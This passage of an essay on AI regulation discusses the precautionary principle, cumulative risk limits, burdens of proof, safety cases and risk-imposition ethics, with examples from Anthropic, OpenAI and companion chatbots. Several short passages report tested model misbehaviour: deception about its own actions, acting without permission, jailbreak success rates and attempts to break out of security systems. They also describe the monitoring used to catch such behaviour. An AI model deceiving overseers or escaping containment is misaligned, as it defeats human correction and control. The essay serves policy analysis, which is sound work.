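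Lawyers still dispute the precautionary principle's exact content. The Rio Declaration asks states to apply precaution "according to their capabilities" and forbids them from using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, which is much weaker than ordering them to regulate. The right to life partly fills this gap by giving states a duty to protect people. Germany's Constitutional Court relied on a similar duty in the collider case, but it left disputed science largely to the government. A state might satisfy such a loose duty just by requiring developers to file reports.

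The evidence is also weak, because Druzin and colleagues rely on general agreement that the risk is above zero, which is less than the judges in *Pfizer* asked for. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, similarly complained that SB 1047 would force developers into "speculative fiction". Tokson's historical precedents and the break-in at Hugging Face are a better answer to that complaint than the claim that the risk isn't zero. Druzin and colleagues also concede that no international framework for this threat exists yet. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, adopted in May 2024, doesn't specifically address the threat.

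### Restrictions have worst cases too

Sunstein objects that strong versions of the principle forbid every option and so give no guidance. If the government must prevent any possible risk to health, it must stop the hospital model because criminals might use it, and also allow it because patients might die without it. Martin Peterson once formulated a version that tells decision-makers to rule out any option with a non-zero chance of an outcome below some fixed level. In the original hospital case, this rules out both releasing the model and delaying it.

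Randall replies that Sunstein has picked an unusual version of the precautionary principle. He argues that most versions apply only to severe harms, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. Daniel Steel suggests avoiding the contradiction by specifying the harm to be avoided, then choosing the least demanding level of evidence at which the principle doesn't prohibit its own remedy.

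Suppose the harm is that a whole region's hospitals can't treat emergency patients. If any imaginable danger counts as evidence, the rule prohibits delaying the model as well as releasing it, because the withheld model might have found a flaw that attackers later use. The regulator therefore decides to count a danger only if someone has demonstrated the main step towards the harm. The danger from release still counts, because testers have already demonstrated the break-in, but the danger from delay doesn't unless the developer can demonstrate that the model finds serious flaws that existing tools miss.

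The developer may well be able to show that restricting the model is also dangerous. Some opponents of AI restrictions argue that limits on development increase the danger, because defenders lose their best tools or because careful developers stop while careless ones continue. Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones makes this more plausible. Such claims should be treated the same way as the claims they oppose. If the developer shows that the model finds new flaws, the regulator faces credible dangers whether or not she restricts it, and she should look for a different remedy, such as letting hospitals use the model six months before anyone else.

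Sunstein also attacks the weak version as trivial, arguing that everyone already agrees that a lack of absolute proof is no reason for inaction. The histories of leaded petrol and asbestos suggest otherwise. With asbestos, officials often ignored the danger because nobody had proved the link to lung disease. Steel argues that the weak version also limits how governments decide, because it excludes any procedure that needs numerical probabilities to produce an answer, including ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

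Peterson makes a more technical objection, claiming to have proved that every serious version of the principle conflicts with reasonable conditions of rational choice. In an invented example of such a conflict, a regulator always prefers the option with the smaller chance of catastrophe, but like most people, she also thinks that a large enough benefit can outweigh a tiny increase in that chance. Her rule requires her to refuse a cure for cancer that makes a catastrophe more likely by one in a trillion, even though she thinks the cure is worth the added risk.

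Randall answers that Peterson assumes a decision-maker who can list every outcome, rank them all and judge which are more likely, and that someone with that much information doesn't need a precautionary principle. This answer is only partly convincing, because a regulator may know that one model is more dangerous than another without being able to quantify the danger of either. The regulator does better to avoid absolute preferences. Under a rule that applies only above some level of harm and evidence, an extra chance of one in a trillion wouldn't count against the cure.

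### Tiny chances of vast losses

Critics also complain that anyone could win an argument about precaution by imagining a large enough disaster. Some defenders of the principle invite this criticism by holding that the probability of a very large harm is almost irrelevant if the harm is scientifically plausible.

The expected-harm test has a worse version of the same problem. The hospital delay breaks even at a 0.8% chance of a $500 billion loss. If the loss were $600 trillion, the price Posner put on humanity, a delay with the same cost and effect would break even at a chance of 1 in 150,000. If counting future generations made the loss a million times larger, the break-even chance would fall to 1 in 150 billion, and nobody could show that the true chance was smaller.

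Expected losses are also unstable when larger disasters are only slightly rarer than smaller ones. If disasters that do ten times the damage are 20 times rarer, each tenfold step up in damage adds half as much to the average loss as the step before, and the largest disasters hardly matter. If disasters are only five times rarer at each step, each step adds twice as much as the last, and the average depends mostly on the largest disaster the analyst chose to include. There are too few catastrophes on record to tell which pattern AI disasters would follow.

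A precautionary rule with a fixed evidence requirement is better at resisting exaggerated claims of harm. Once a harm counts as catastrophic, describing it as a million times worse doesn't reduce the evidence that the rule demands. Under *Pfizer*, conjecture isn't enough, even when the conjecture is about the end of the world. But Resnik points out that a plausible threat can still be almost impossible, and a fixed requirement treats such a threat the same as a likely one. That is a reason to keep the remedy proportionate, and to prefer less burdensome measures when the evidence barely meets the requirement.

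### Two hundred small risks

*Time for Caution* (Thoma, 2020) identifies a further difficulty with precautionary rules that use thresholds, which call for action when a possible harm is likely enough and severe enough. Risks that large typically build up over time from many separate choices, and the rules don't specify whether to judge each choice or all of them together.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh applies this problem of scope to AI. Suppose a government acts only on risks of 1% or more, and each new model adds a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. No single release reaches the threshold, so the government allows each one. After 200 releases, if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. The total passes 1% at the eleventh release, but the eleventh model is no more dangerous than the tenth, so its developer could fairly ask why the government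 restricted that one. Vredenburgh adds that the threshold is probably vague, so officials may not notice when they cross it.

She concludes that the principle can support opposite decisions, depending on how many releases officials consider at once. A single release carries a very small risk and a large benefit, so precaution may even require officials to allow it. If they consider all the releases together, precaution would probably require them to stop. The risks add up, as the lead from exhaust and food did in Judge Wright's *Ethyl* example.

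The expected-harm test mostly avoids the problem, because it adds up the risks instead of comparing each one with a threshold. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $500 billion, so that each release carries an expected loss of $500 million. If each release brings $2 billion in benefits, all 200 bring $400 billion, against a total expected loss of about $91 billion. If each brings only $300 million, the expected loss exceeds the benefits both for each release and for all 200 together. The regulator gets the same answer at either scope, but only because she knows the figure of 0.1%, and she turned to precaution because she had no such figure.

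Some risks also build up without any visible failures. Vredenburgh's example is banking, where decades of deregulation let banks hold less and less cash in reserve. Until reserves reached a tipping point, a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so there were no failures to alarm regulators. If many parts of society come to depend on connected AI systems, their weaknesses could grow unnoticed in the same way. She suggests testing how well the whole system copes with shocks, much as central banks now do with stress tests.

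She doubts that politicians will choose a wide scope, given how short-sighted they have been about climate change. A serious accident might change their minds, but she finds it morally troubling for a regulator to leave rules lax while hoping for an accident, because the regulator would be using the victims to persuade everybody else.

### A limit on total risk

One possible solution is for a government to limit the total risk that all new models together may add, for example to a 1% chance of catastrophe over the next ten years. If each model adds 0.1%, that allows ten releases. The government could then refuse an eleventh model that is no riskier than the others because the limit has been reached, just as a regulator can turn away a fishing boat once the quota has run out.

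Somebody still has to choose the period the limit covers and the systems that count toward it. The period matters because a limit of 1% a year allows a 63% chance of catastrophe over a century. The government would also have to divide the allowance among developers. If it goes to whoever applies first, developers have a reason to rush. If the government sells it, the richest companies may buy it all, whatever their models are for.

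Measurement is a bigger problem, because nobody can tell whether a release adds a 0.1% or a 0.001% risk of catastrophe. Even if everyone agreed on 0.1%, the total for 200 releases would depend on how the risks are related. It would still be 0.1% if every model would fail for the same hidden reason, since either all 200 would cause a catastrophe or none would, but it would be 20% if no two could ever fail together. A government would probably have to count something it can observe, such as the number of models above a certain capability level or the number of serious incidents in a year. Officials could then stop new releases after, say, three incidents like the one at Hugging Face until developers had explained and fixed the cause. Such a limit would be crude, but it would apply to the whole industry, and nobody would have to prove that the latest model was the dangerous one.

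In *Pfizer*, the judges held that scientists assess a risk and that a public authority decides how much of it society should accept. Segnana agrees, because scientific advisers have neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibility. By that reasoning, neither AI developers nor a government's expert testers should set the limit on acceptable risk. A legislature could set it, but only for the models it can control. If five countries each allowed a separate 1% risk of a disaster that would cross every border, everyone would face a risk of nearly 5%. To keep the total at 1%, the five would have to agree on how to divide that 1% among themselves.

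## Who has to prove what

Even if governments agree on a limit for total risk, a regulator and a developer may disagree about whether the next model fits within it, and the evidence may not settle the matter. The burden of proof determines which side loses in that case. The developer may release the model if the regulator bears the burden, but has to wait if the burden is on the developer.

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. In an American court, a prosecutor and a person suing for damages both bear the burden of proof, but the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the person suing usually only has to show that their claim is more likely true than not. Lawmakers sometimes confuse the burden with the standard. The Hawaii Senate's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a bill that never passed, would have made every AI developer prove its product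 safe, and would have given developers of riskier products "a higher burden of proof". Since every developer would already have had the burden, the phrase presumably meant a higher standard.

A rule also has to specify what someone must prove. In the benzene case, a plurality of the U.S. Supreme Court required OSHA to prove that a significant risk was more likely than not. It rejected a policy that left industry to prove that some level of exposure was safe.

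### Three states of evidence

The evidence about a model can show that it is dangerous, show that it is safe, or show neither.

| Evidence | Regulator bears the burden | Developer bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Danger shown | Restrict | Restrict |
| Safety shown | Allow | Allow |
| Neither shown | Allow | Restrict |

The burden of proof changes the result only when the evidence shows neither that a system is safe nor that it is dangerous. For example, OpenAI didn't need a rule about the burden of proof when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI had found in testing that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

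Reversing the burden of proof matters most when the standard of proof is high, because the evidence is then more likely to prove neither side's claim. Suppose the hospital regulator is 45% sure that the model can get past a typical hospital's defences, and so 55% sure that it can't. If each side only has to show that its claim is more likely true than not, the developer wins whoever bears the burden. If the standard is 95%, neither side has proved its claim, so the regulator must allow the release if the burden is hers and delay it if the burden is the developer's.

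When harms are rare, the evidence often shows neither that a model is dangerous nor that it is safe, because tests can reveal danger much more easily than safety. Suppose a model counts as safe if it helps attackers with fewer than one request in a million, and testers try 3,000 requests. If the model grants even one, they have good evidence that it is over the limit, since a model exactly at the limit would have only a 0.3% chance of doing so. If it refuses all 3,000, they are still far from showing that it is safe. By the rule of three, showing that with 95% confidence would take three million requests, all refused. When harms are unprecedented, neither side has past cases to rely on.

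The burden of proof can fall on either the regulator or the developer under both the forecast standard and the protection standard. Under the forecast standard, if the developer had to show that the chance of an attack was below the break-even probability of 0.8%, it would fail, because it couldn't persuade the forecasters who put the chance at 1 in 50. Under the protection standard, the regulator could establish the hazard and the exposure, then leave the developer to show that its filters make the delay unnecessary. That is still difficult, but the developer can test its filters.

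### When a company can't rule out danger

AI companies have sometimes put the burden of proof on themselves. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. One capability threshold in Anthropic's policy is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model needs the stronger safeguards if it reaches this threshold, or if Anthropic has not yet determined that it is far enough below.

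Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 reached the threshold. But the model clearly outperformed its predecessor on some of the relevant tests, and some outside testers said it performed differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for the safeguards, so it switched them on. Other AI models checked requests and answers and blocked a narrow range of help with biological weapons. The company offered rewards to people who found ways around these filters. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems.

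Anthropic responded to the finding with safeguards rather than a ban, and it could remove them if later tests showed they were unnecessary. Applying the safeguards was also quicker than determining whether Opus 4 needed them. Anthropic noted that tests take longer as models approach a threshold, and it had started preparing the safeguards before it knew whether they would be required.

OpenAI did something similar in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use a computer to carry out tasks. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it rated the agent "High" for biology as a precaution and applied the safeguards for that level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had outlined its preparations in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold.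 OpenAI later went further with hacking and, before testing any new models, planned "as though each new model could reach" the High level.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the higher "Critical" level for hacking. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent, including during training.

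OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days later, cites the evidence about Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face as reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training. By then the company had also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run until it had more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model would do what people intended. OpenAI required this evidence even though nobody had shown that the run would be dangerous.

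OpenAI used the same rule on a smaller scale in its new monitoring system. When a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimated that the system adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an expert-led test in which the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. Yet OpenAI had restarted the large training run four days earlier. It now planned to release Astra and, at first, limit advanced hacking work to a small group of testers.

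OpenAI could release Astra even after tests showed it had a dangerous ability, because the company's framework assesses abilities and safeguards separately. Once the tests had shown the danger, OpenAI had to show that its safeguards were good enough. The evidence for the safeguards was less conclusive. When testers used known tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for an earlier model. Other filters had to catch the remaining requests, about one in 12. In another set of tests, Astra never tried to break into the surrounding security systems, while the earlier model tried 56% of the time. However, that result only puts an upper bound on how often Astra would try.

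Critics can object that nobody can completely rule out a danger, so "cannot rule out" could justify restricting anything. The companies mostly avoided this problem with Opus 4 and Astra by acting only after tests suggested that a model was close to a published threshold. But each company chose its own threshold and judged its own evidence.

Anthropic said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4, the company's next level of protection. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the company's policy didn't publicly define that level, although Anthropic had promised in 2023 to do so by the time it reached level 3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Even so, outsiders can't check whether a company has met its burden of proof unless they know what it had to prove.

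### Safety cases

Under a "cannot rule out" trigger, somebody still has to notice signs of danger. A safety case reverses the burden more fully, because the developer has to argue for safety from the start. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them.

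A safety case starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. In the hospital-network case, the developer's main claim might be that releasing the model with its filters on won't leave hospitals unable to treat emergency patients. It could support this with three smaller claims:

1. Attackers can't get past the filters. Forty skilled testers tried for a month and failed.
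2. If an attacker does get past them, staff will cut off access in time. In 20 rehearsals they did so within an hour, and the fastest attack took six hours.
3. Nobody can steal the model and run it without the filters. An outside security firm tried to and failed.

The case fails if the evidence doesn't support any one of the claims it needs, or if all three claims could be true and hospitals would still be in danger. Suppose the regulator learns that the attackers in the rehearsals were beginners. The second claim then lacks good evidence, and the developer has to repeat the rehearsals or show that the case works without them. The regulator doesn't have to show that an attack is likely.

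The standard of proof should apply to the whole argument, not just to each part. If a case needs ten independent claims to be true and each is 95% likely, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability. According to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that older company frameworks had concentrated on releasing finished models. The break-in at Hugging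 Face had shown that a model could do harm before its release.

According to Bu (卜), in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the training team's case for a run has to cover how the team trains the model to behave, confines it and monitors it. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a newly discovered security flaw, could invalidate the case.

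The vetoes put the burden of proof on the training team, because one unconvinced reviewer can stop a run. The dissenting report also makes it harder for the team to leave out awkward evidence. But the reviewers all work for a company that wants to finish the model. Mowshowitz doubts the guidelines would be enough, though he thinks fully implementing them would be a huge improvement on current practice.

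In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the company had introduced safety cases, and that a model now had to pass a safety review before each new stage of development or release. The company accepted that these requirements slow its releases. Later that month, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that all developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. If only one company accepts this burden of proof, its rivals can use the delay to overtake it.

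### Why drugs are easier

In the United States, drug approval puts the burden of proof on the seller. A company has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. It can do this because trials imitate real use fairly well. Volunteers take the drug at the intended dose, researchers compare them with people who didn't take it, and later patients mostly respond as the volunteers did.

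A drug trial of 3,000 people will probably miss a side effect that harms one patient in 10,000. Regulators approve a drug for a stated use if its benefits outweigh its known risks, and they don't require proof that it is harmless.

A general-purpose AI model has no single intended use, and some of its users will try to make it do harm. The developer can hire people to imitate those users, but it can't test the model with the real ones, such as the criminals who will attack hospitals next year.

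### The case against reversing the burden

The Hawaii bill had few of the limits that make drug approval workable. It would have barred anyone from deploying an AI product in the state without giving a new government office "affirmative proof establishing the product's safety", but it didn't define safety. Its definition of the precautionary principle was very close to the one Sunstein criticizes, so the bill could have required regulation even on speculative evidence.

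Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* objects that this kind of rule makes inventors prove that a product will never harm anyone, which nobody could do for fire or the wheel. It quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who compares an AI model to a word processor or a web browser. The maker of a general tool can't ensure that nobody will misuse it. Howard was criticising legal liability, and warned that only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to make such tools. Requiring proof in advance could have the same effect.

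The magazine also quotes the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whose 1988 book *Searching for Safety* criticised "trial without error". He argued that if people have to know how something will turn out before they try it, they can't do anything at all. He also argued that when trying new things becomes more expensive, people try fewer of them, and hazards that those new things would have reduced go on causing harm.

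Suppose a region's doctors miss 100 cancers a year. With a new AI model they would miss 80 in the first year and, if the developer could learn from the model's mistakes in use, 60 in the second and 45 in the third. Now suppose a law meant to protect patients bans the model until its developer can show that doctors using it would miss fewer than 50 a year. If the developer can learn only from real use, the model never qualifies, and over three years the doctors miss 300 cancers instead of 185.

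Wildavsky's argument is strongest when each mistake is small enough to recover from and clear enough to learn from. It is weaker for an attack that shuts down a whole region's hospitals, because learning from that mistake would cost $500 billion. In August 2026, OpenAI used smaller training runs to gather evidence about whether to start the largest one, which suggests that developers can keep learning while they bear the burden of proof. But small trials may miss dangers that appear only in larger models. Help Net Security also reports that the new security requirements caused OpenAI significant costs and delays, which a smaller company might not be able to afford.

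Hawaii's chief information officer raised more practical objections in *Written Testimony of Douglas Murdock* (Murdock, 2024). He warned that the new office wouldn't find enough qualified experts, and that developers might have to update their filings daily or weekly because AI products change so often. The industry group TechNet, testifying on the same bill, complained that it could cover spam filters and product recommendations, and that nobody knew what would count as "affirmative proof".

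A Senate committee deferred the bill on 15 February 2024, according to LegiScan's *HI SB2572* (2024). The Hawaii House of Representatives' *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) replaced a similar proposal with a working group. The Hawaii Senate's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) revived the requirement for affirmative proof but still didn't define "safe".

### What a developer can fairly have to prove

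Supporters of a reversed burden of proof can reply that the developer holds most of the evidence, including the training records and the logs of every test, and has the model before anyone else does. The hospital regulator can examine only what the developer shows her. If she bears the burden, the developer can benefit from a lack of evidence, as the makers of leaded petrol could, or withhold its results. Shifting the burden to the developer makes any gap in the evidence count against the release.

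This is a good argument for making developers produce evidence, which is different from making them lose when the evidence is inconclusive. A legislature could order a developer to hand over its test results and still require the regulator to prove the danger from them. Murdock preferred roughly this kind of rule, under which companies deploying the newer forms of AI would submit their internal controls for review, and anyone distributing a product that caused harm would be liable even if they hadn't been careless. Such a rule works well if the developer's files show whether its product is dangerous, but if nobody knows, the legislature still has to decide which side loses.

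Supporters can also answer Howard by asking for something narrower than proof that a tool is harmless. Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4 had to prevent extended help with certain weapons, but not to stop someone from learning the chemical formula for sarin, which is easy to find elsewhere. The security controls mainly had to stop thieves who weren't working for a government. The hospital regulator could likewise require the developer to show that skilled testers can't use the model to break into a copy of a hospital network within a month. A rule that applied only to the most capable models wouldn't affect spam filters.

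A narrower proof covers fewer dangers. A model could pass the hospital test and still help someone attack a power station. A developer could also choose a test it knew its model would pass, so someone else should choose the test.

Hawaii's attorney general suggested defining "safe" as a judgement that considers the levels of risk and harm and the potential benefits. She also suggested requiring the new office's written approval, because the bill's heading mentioned prior approval but its text only required developers to submit their proof. Under her definition, developers could have met the burden of proof, much as drug makers can, and the office would have decided how much risk was acceptable. TechNet thought the legislature should settle many of the bill's policy questions itself, as Justice Rehnquist had wanted Congress to do for benzene.

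## What exposed people and restricted people can each claim

The side that loses under a burden of proof may still have a fair complaint that it bears a loss or risk for somebody else's benefit. If the regulator allows the hospital model, criminals may use it to attack patients who had no say in its release. If she delays it, a developer who has hurt nobody loses six months of sales, and other patients lose a tool that might have found their cancer.

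### When imposing a risk wrongs someone

Suppose a man loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the neighbour never learns what happened. Smith (2024) notes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that this looks like a violation of the neighbour's rights even though nobody is hurt. A bystander could have used force to stop the man, a court could punish him, and his enjoyment, however great, would not excuse him.

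But people can't have a right against every risk. Even making toast adds a chance, perhaps one in billions, of a fire that kills a neighbour. Smith shows that forbidding only risks above a threshold, such as 1 in 500,000, doesn't solve the problem. If the man picks his gun at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, the chance of killing his neighbour is 1 in 600,000. The threshold allows this, but it is still plainly wrong.

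A threshold also favours spreading danger across many people. Pouring a toxic chemical into a pond might give one neighbour a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, while pouring it into a river might give each of a million people a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. The threshold allows pouring it only into the river, although the chance that somebody gets hurt is then about 63% if the risks are independent.

Smith doesn't think the gunman's intentions explain the difference either, because a man who plays the game only for a promised slice of toast is hardly any better. Smith proposes considering how abnormal the harm would be as well as how probable. Roughly, a harm is abnormal if it would need explaining, as when a toaster burns down the house next door. A loaded gun that fires is working normally. A model that helps attackers when they ask would seem more like the gun, even if few of them succeed.

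Getting permission from everyone exposed to a risk isn't practical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if every risk needed actual consent, any resident could veto anyone else's driving. It suggests that each person has a right not to be put at risk, but that others may sometimes override it, for example when people exchange risks and benefits fairly. Drivers do this when each endangers the others and accepts the same danger in return.

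So the strength of a person's complaint depends partly on whether they agreed to the risk, share in its benefits, can avoid it and could receive compensation. A regulator can check most of this without a forecast:

| Person at risk | Consent | Share in the benefits | Ability to avoid the risk | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver in a town | Yes, by driving | Yes | Partly | Insurance covers most injuries |
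| Patient in a hospital that attackers might target | No | Perhaps, if doctors use the model | No | None for a death |
| Adult using a companion chatbot | Yes, if they understand the product | Yes | Yes, unless they have become dependent on it | Possible for some losses |
| Child using a companion chatbot | Doubtful | Perhaps | Depends mostly on parents | None for a death |

### One death among a million people

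Even people who share in the benefits of a risk may have a complaint if they end up suffering all of the harm. Contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, offers a way to judge when they do. Under contractualism, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any set of principles that allowed it. Each person's objection counts separately, so many small complaints never add up to outweigh a large one. On this view, it is wrong to kill one person to spare ten million others slight discomfort.

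Suppose a city hands its traffic lights to an AI system. Each of its million residents saves an hour a year and values that hour at $20. One resident will die in a crash that the old lights would have prevented, but nobody can tell who. Each resident would pay $10 to avoid a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death.

If the city judges the new lights by each person's chances beforehand (the *ex ante* view), nobody has reason to object, because each resident gains $20 and takes on a risk that she counts as a $10 loss. If it judges them by the losses of the person who ends up harmed (the *ex post* view), it has to keep the old lights, because one resident would lose her life with the new system and nobody would lose more than an hour a year without it.

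Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the *ex ante* view. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains that Frick starts with a single person. A guardian who cared only about one resident would accept the new lights for her. The same is true for every resident, so the city can tell each of them, including the one who later dies, that it did what was best for her at the time.

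In Frick's example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with one paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed, but if it fails, the child dies. Many parents would choose the second for their own child, but the *ex post* view rules it out because about 1,000 children would die.

Rüger replies with a villain who has shut 26 hostages in glass boxes and forces someone else to choose his target. The choice is between the one weak box, where the shot would kill the person inside, and the other 25, whose thicker glass would save the hostages but leave them scarred. Death counts as 0, full health as 10 and life with the scars as 9.5. If everyone can see who is in the weak box, both views rule out shooting at it. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak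 one. Each hostage's expected score is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so the *ex ante* view permits choosing the weak box, which kills one person to spare 25 their scars. Rüger sees no reason why opaque glass should make this acceptable.

His objection matters for AI because a developer partly controls what it knows. If ignorance of who will suffer makes a release easier to justify, the developer has a reason not to find out. Frick excuses ignorance only when finding out would be too burdensome, so his defence wouldn't cover a developer who skipped an easy test.

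Both views have awkward results. *Ex post* objections make most public policy hard to justify, according to *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), while a fully *ex ante* view is hard to distinguish from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Frick would rescue one trapped miner instead of making the mine safer for 100 others, even if the safety work was expected to save two lives. He accepts that this goes too far if the work would protect 1,000 others and was expected to save 20 lives. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they live under.

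The hospital regulator needs probabilities under both views. Under the *ex ante* view, she needs to know each patient's prospects, but she can't work them out while forecasters disagree so widely about the chance of an attack. The *ex post* view, as *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) describes it, counts a loss in full only if somebody is almost certain to suffer it. Even the most worried forecaster gives the attack only a 2% chance, so the patients' losses would not count in full.

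### Compensation before and after the harm

Endörfer uses the example of falling aircraft parts to show why the timing of compensation matters. Ten million people live under flight paths, and each has a 1 in 1,000,000 lifetime chance of serious injury. Society could pay each of them $0.50, or pay $500,000 to each person who is hit. Both schemes cost about $5 million on average.

On the *ex ante* view, nobody has reason to prefer the second scheme, and everyone should prefer the universal payment if it rose to $1. If Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, then lost an arm, he would get only $1. Endörfer calls this result callous. A defender could answer that people would still have a duty to help Jeb. But the result would still be callous if that help were only a trip to the emergency room, and if it were as generous as $500,000, the *ex post* view would permit air travel too and the *ex ante*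 view would lose its main advantage.

A less restrictive alternative to delaying an AI model would be to allow its release if the developer guarantees to pay victims in full. This could compensate people whose savings are stolen, but not patients who die, and few developers could cover the damage from a $500 billion attack. People who face harms that money can't repair therefore have a stronger claim to prevention.

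### Companion chatbots for children

Companion chatbots, which imitate a friend, a partner or a fictional character, are a hard case because children can't give the same consent as adults and the evidence of harm is incomplete. Many children are exposed to them. In a 2025 survey by the American charity Common Sense Media, 72% of teenagers said they had tried an AI companion.

The most detailed evidence of harm comes from lawsuits. Megan Garcia sued Character.ai and Google over her son's death, and the case ended in a settlement that didn't establish why he died. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. Records of conversations can show what a chatbot told a child in distress, which is good evidence of a hazard, but not how many other children it harmed or helped.

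National statistics might not show whether companion chatbots cause or prevent suicides among teenagers. Suppose ten million teenagers use them, and 1 in 10,000, or 1,000 in total, would die by suicide in a given year anyway. If chatbots raised the risk by 2%, they would cause 20 more deaths, but chance alone can easily move the yearly total by 60 in either direction. Preventing 20 deaths would be just as hard to detect. Researchers also couldn't ethically test for harm by giving vulnerable children a chatbot they suspect is dangerous, much as they couldn't poison volunteers with lead.

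California has chosen fairly light limits. SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires chatbot companies to have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide, including referring users to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must by default remind the user every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. The company must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors. People injured by a violation can sue.

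Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in October 2025. It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, among other things. The bill set no minimum probability for that harm, so a company would have struggled to show that its chatbot could never cause it. Newsom said the bill might lead to a total ban for minors. Later that month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which proposed a nationwide ban on AI companions for minors. At about the same time, Character.ai announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18.

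### Whether vulnerability can replace a forecast

Supporters of a ban who argue that children's vulnerability is reason enough to act also need a credible account of how chatbots hurt children, because children are vulnerable to many things, including bicycles and swimming pools. The lawsuits begin to provide that account.

Vulnerability matters more once someone has given that account. An adult who finds a chatbot harmful can usually stop using it, but a lonely 13-year-old may not recognise the harm, which weakens the argument that users should decide for themselves. The child's vulnerability justifies a crisis referral without a forecast of harm, because a referral places little burden on the child and may help even if the chatbot played no part in the distress.

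A ban needs more evidence because some of the children who would lose their chatbot are vulnerable too. A teenager with nobody else to talk to might be worse off without it. Enforcing a ban could also require adults to prove their age, which would burden people the ban isn't meant to protect. Legislators would have to compare these losses with the harm prevented, which requires at least a rough idea of how common each is.

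Narayanan and Kapoor note on their website, AI as Normal Technology, that harms from AI companions surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many had predicted didn't materialise. Either standard could therefore have failed to protect children. A legislature that waited for a forecast would have missed the danger to them, and one that acted on whichever danger seemed most credible might have spent its time on elections.

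### Beliefs that reasonable people can reject

Developers and users can object that a government needs more than its own worries to restrict them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor make an argument about legitimacy, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A government that limits people's freedom must be able to justify doing so.
2. It can't do this with a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.
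3. Restricting AI development, for example by limiting open releases, limits people's freedom.
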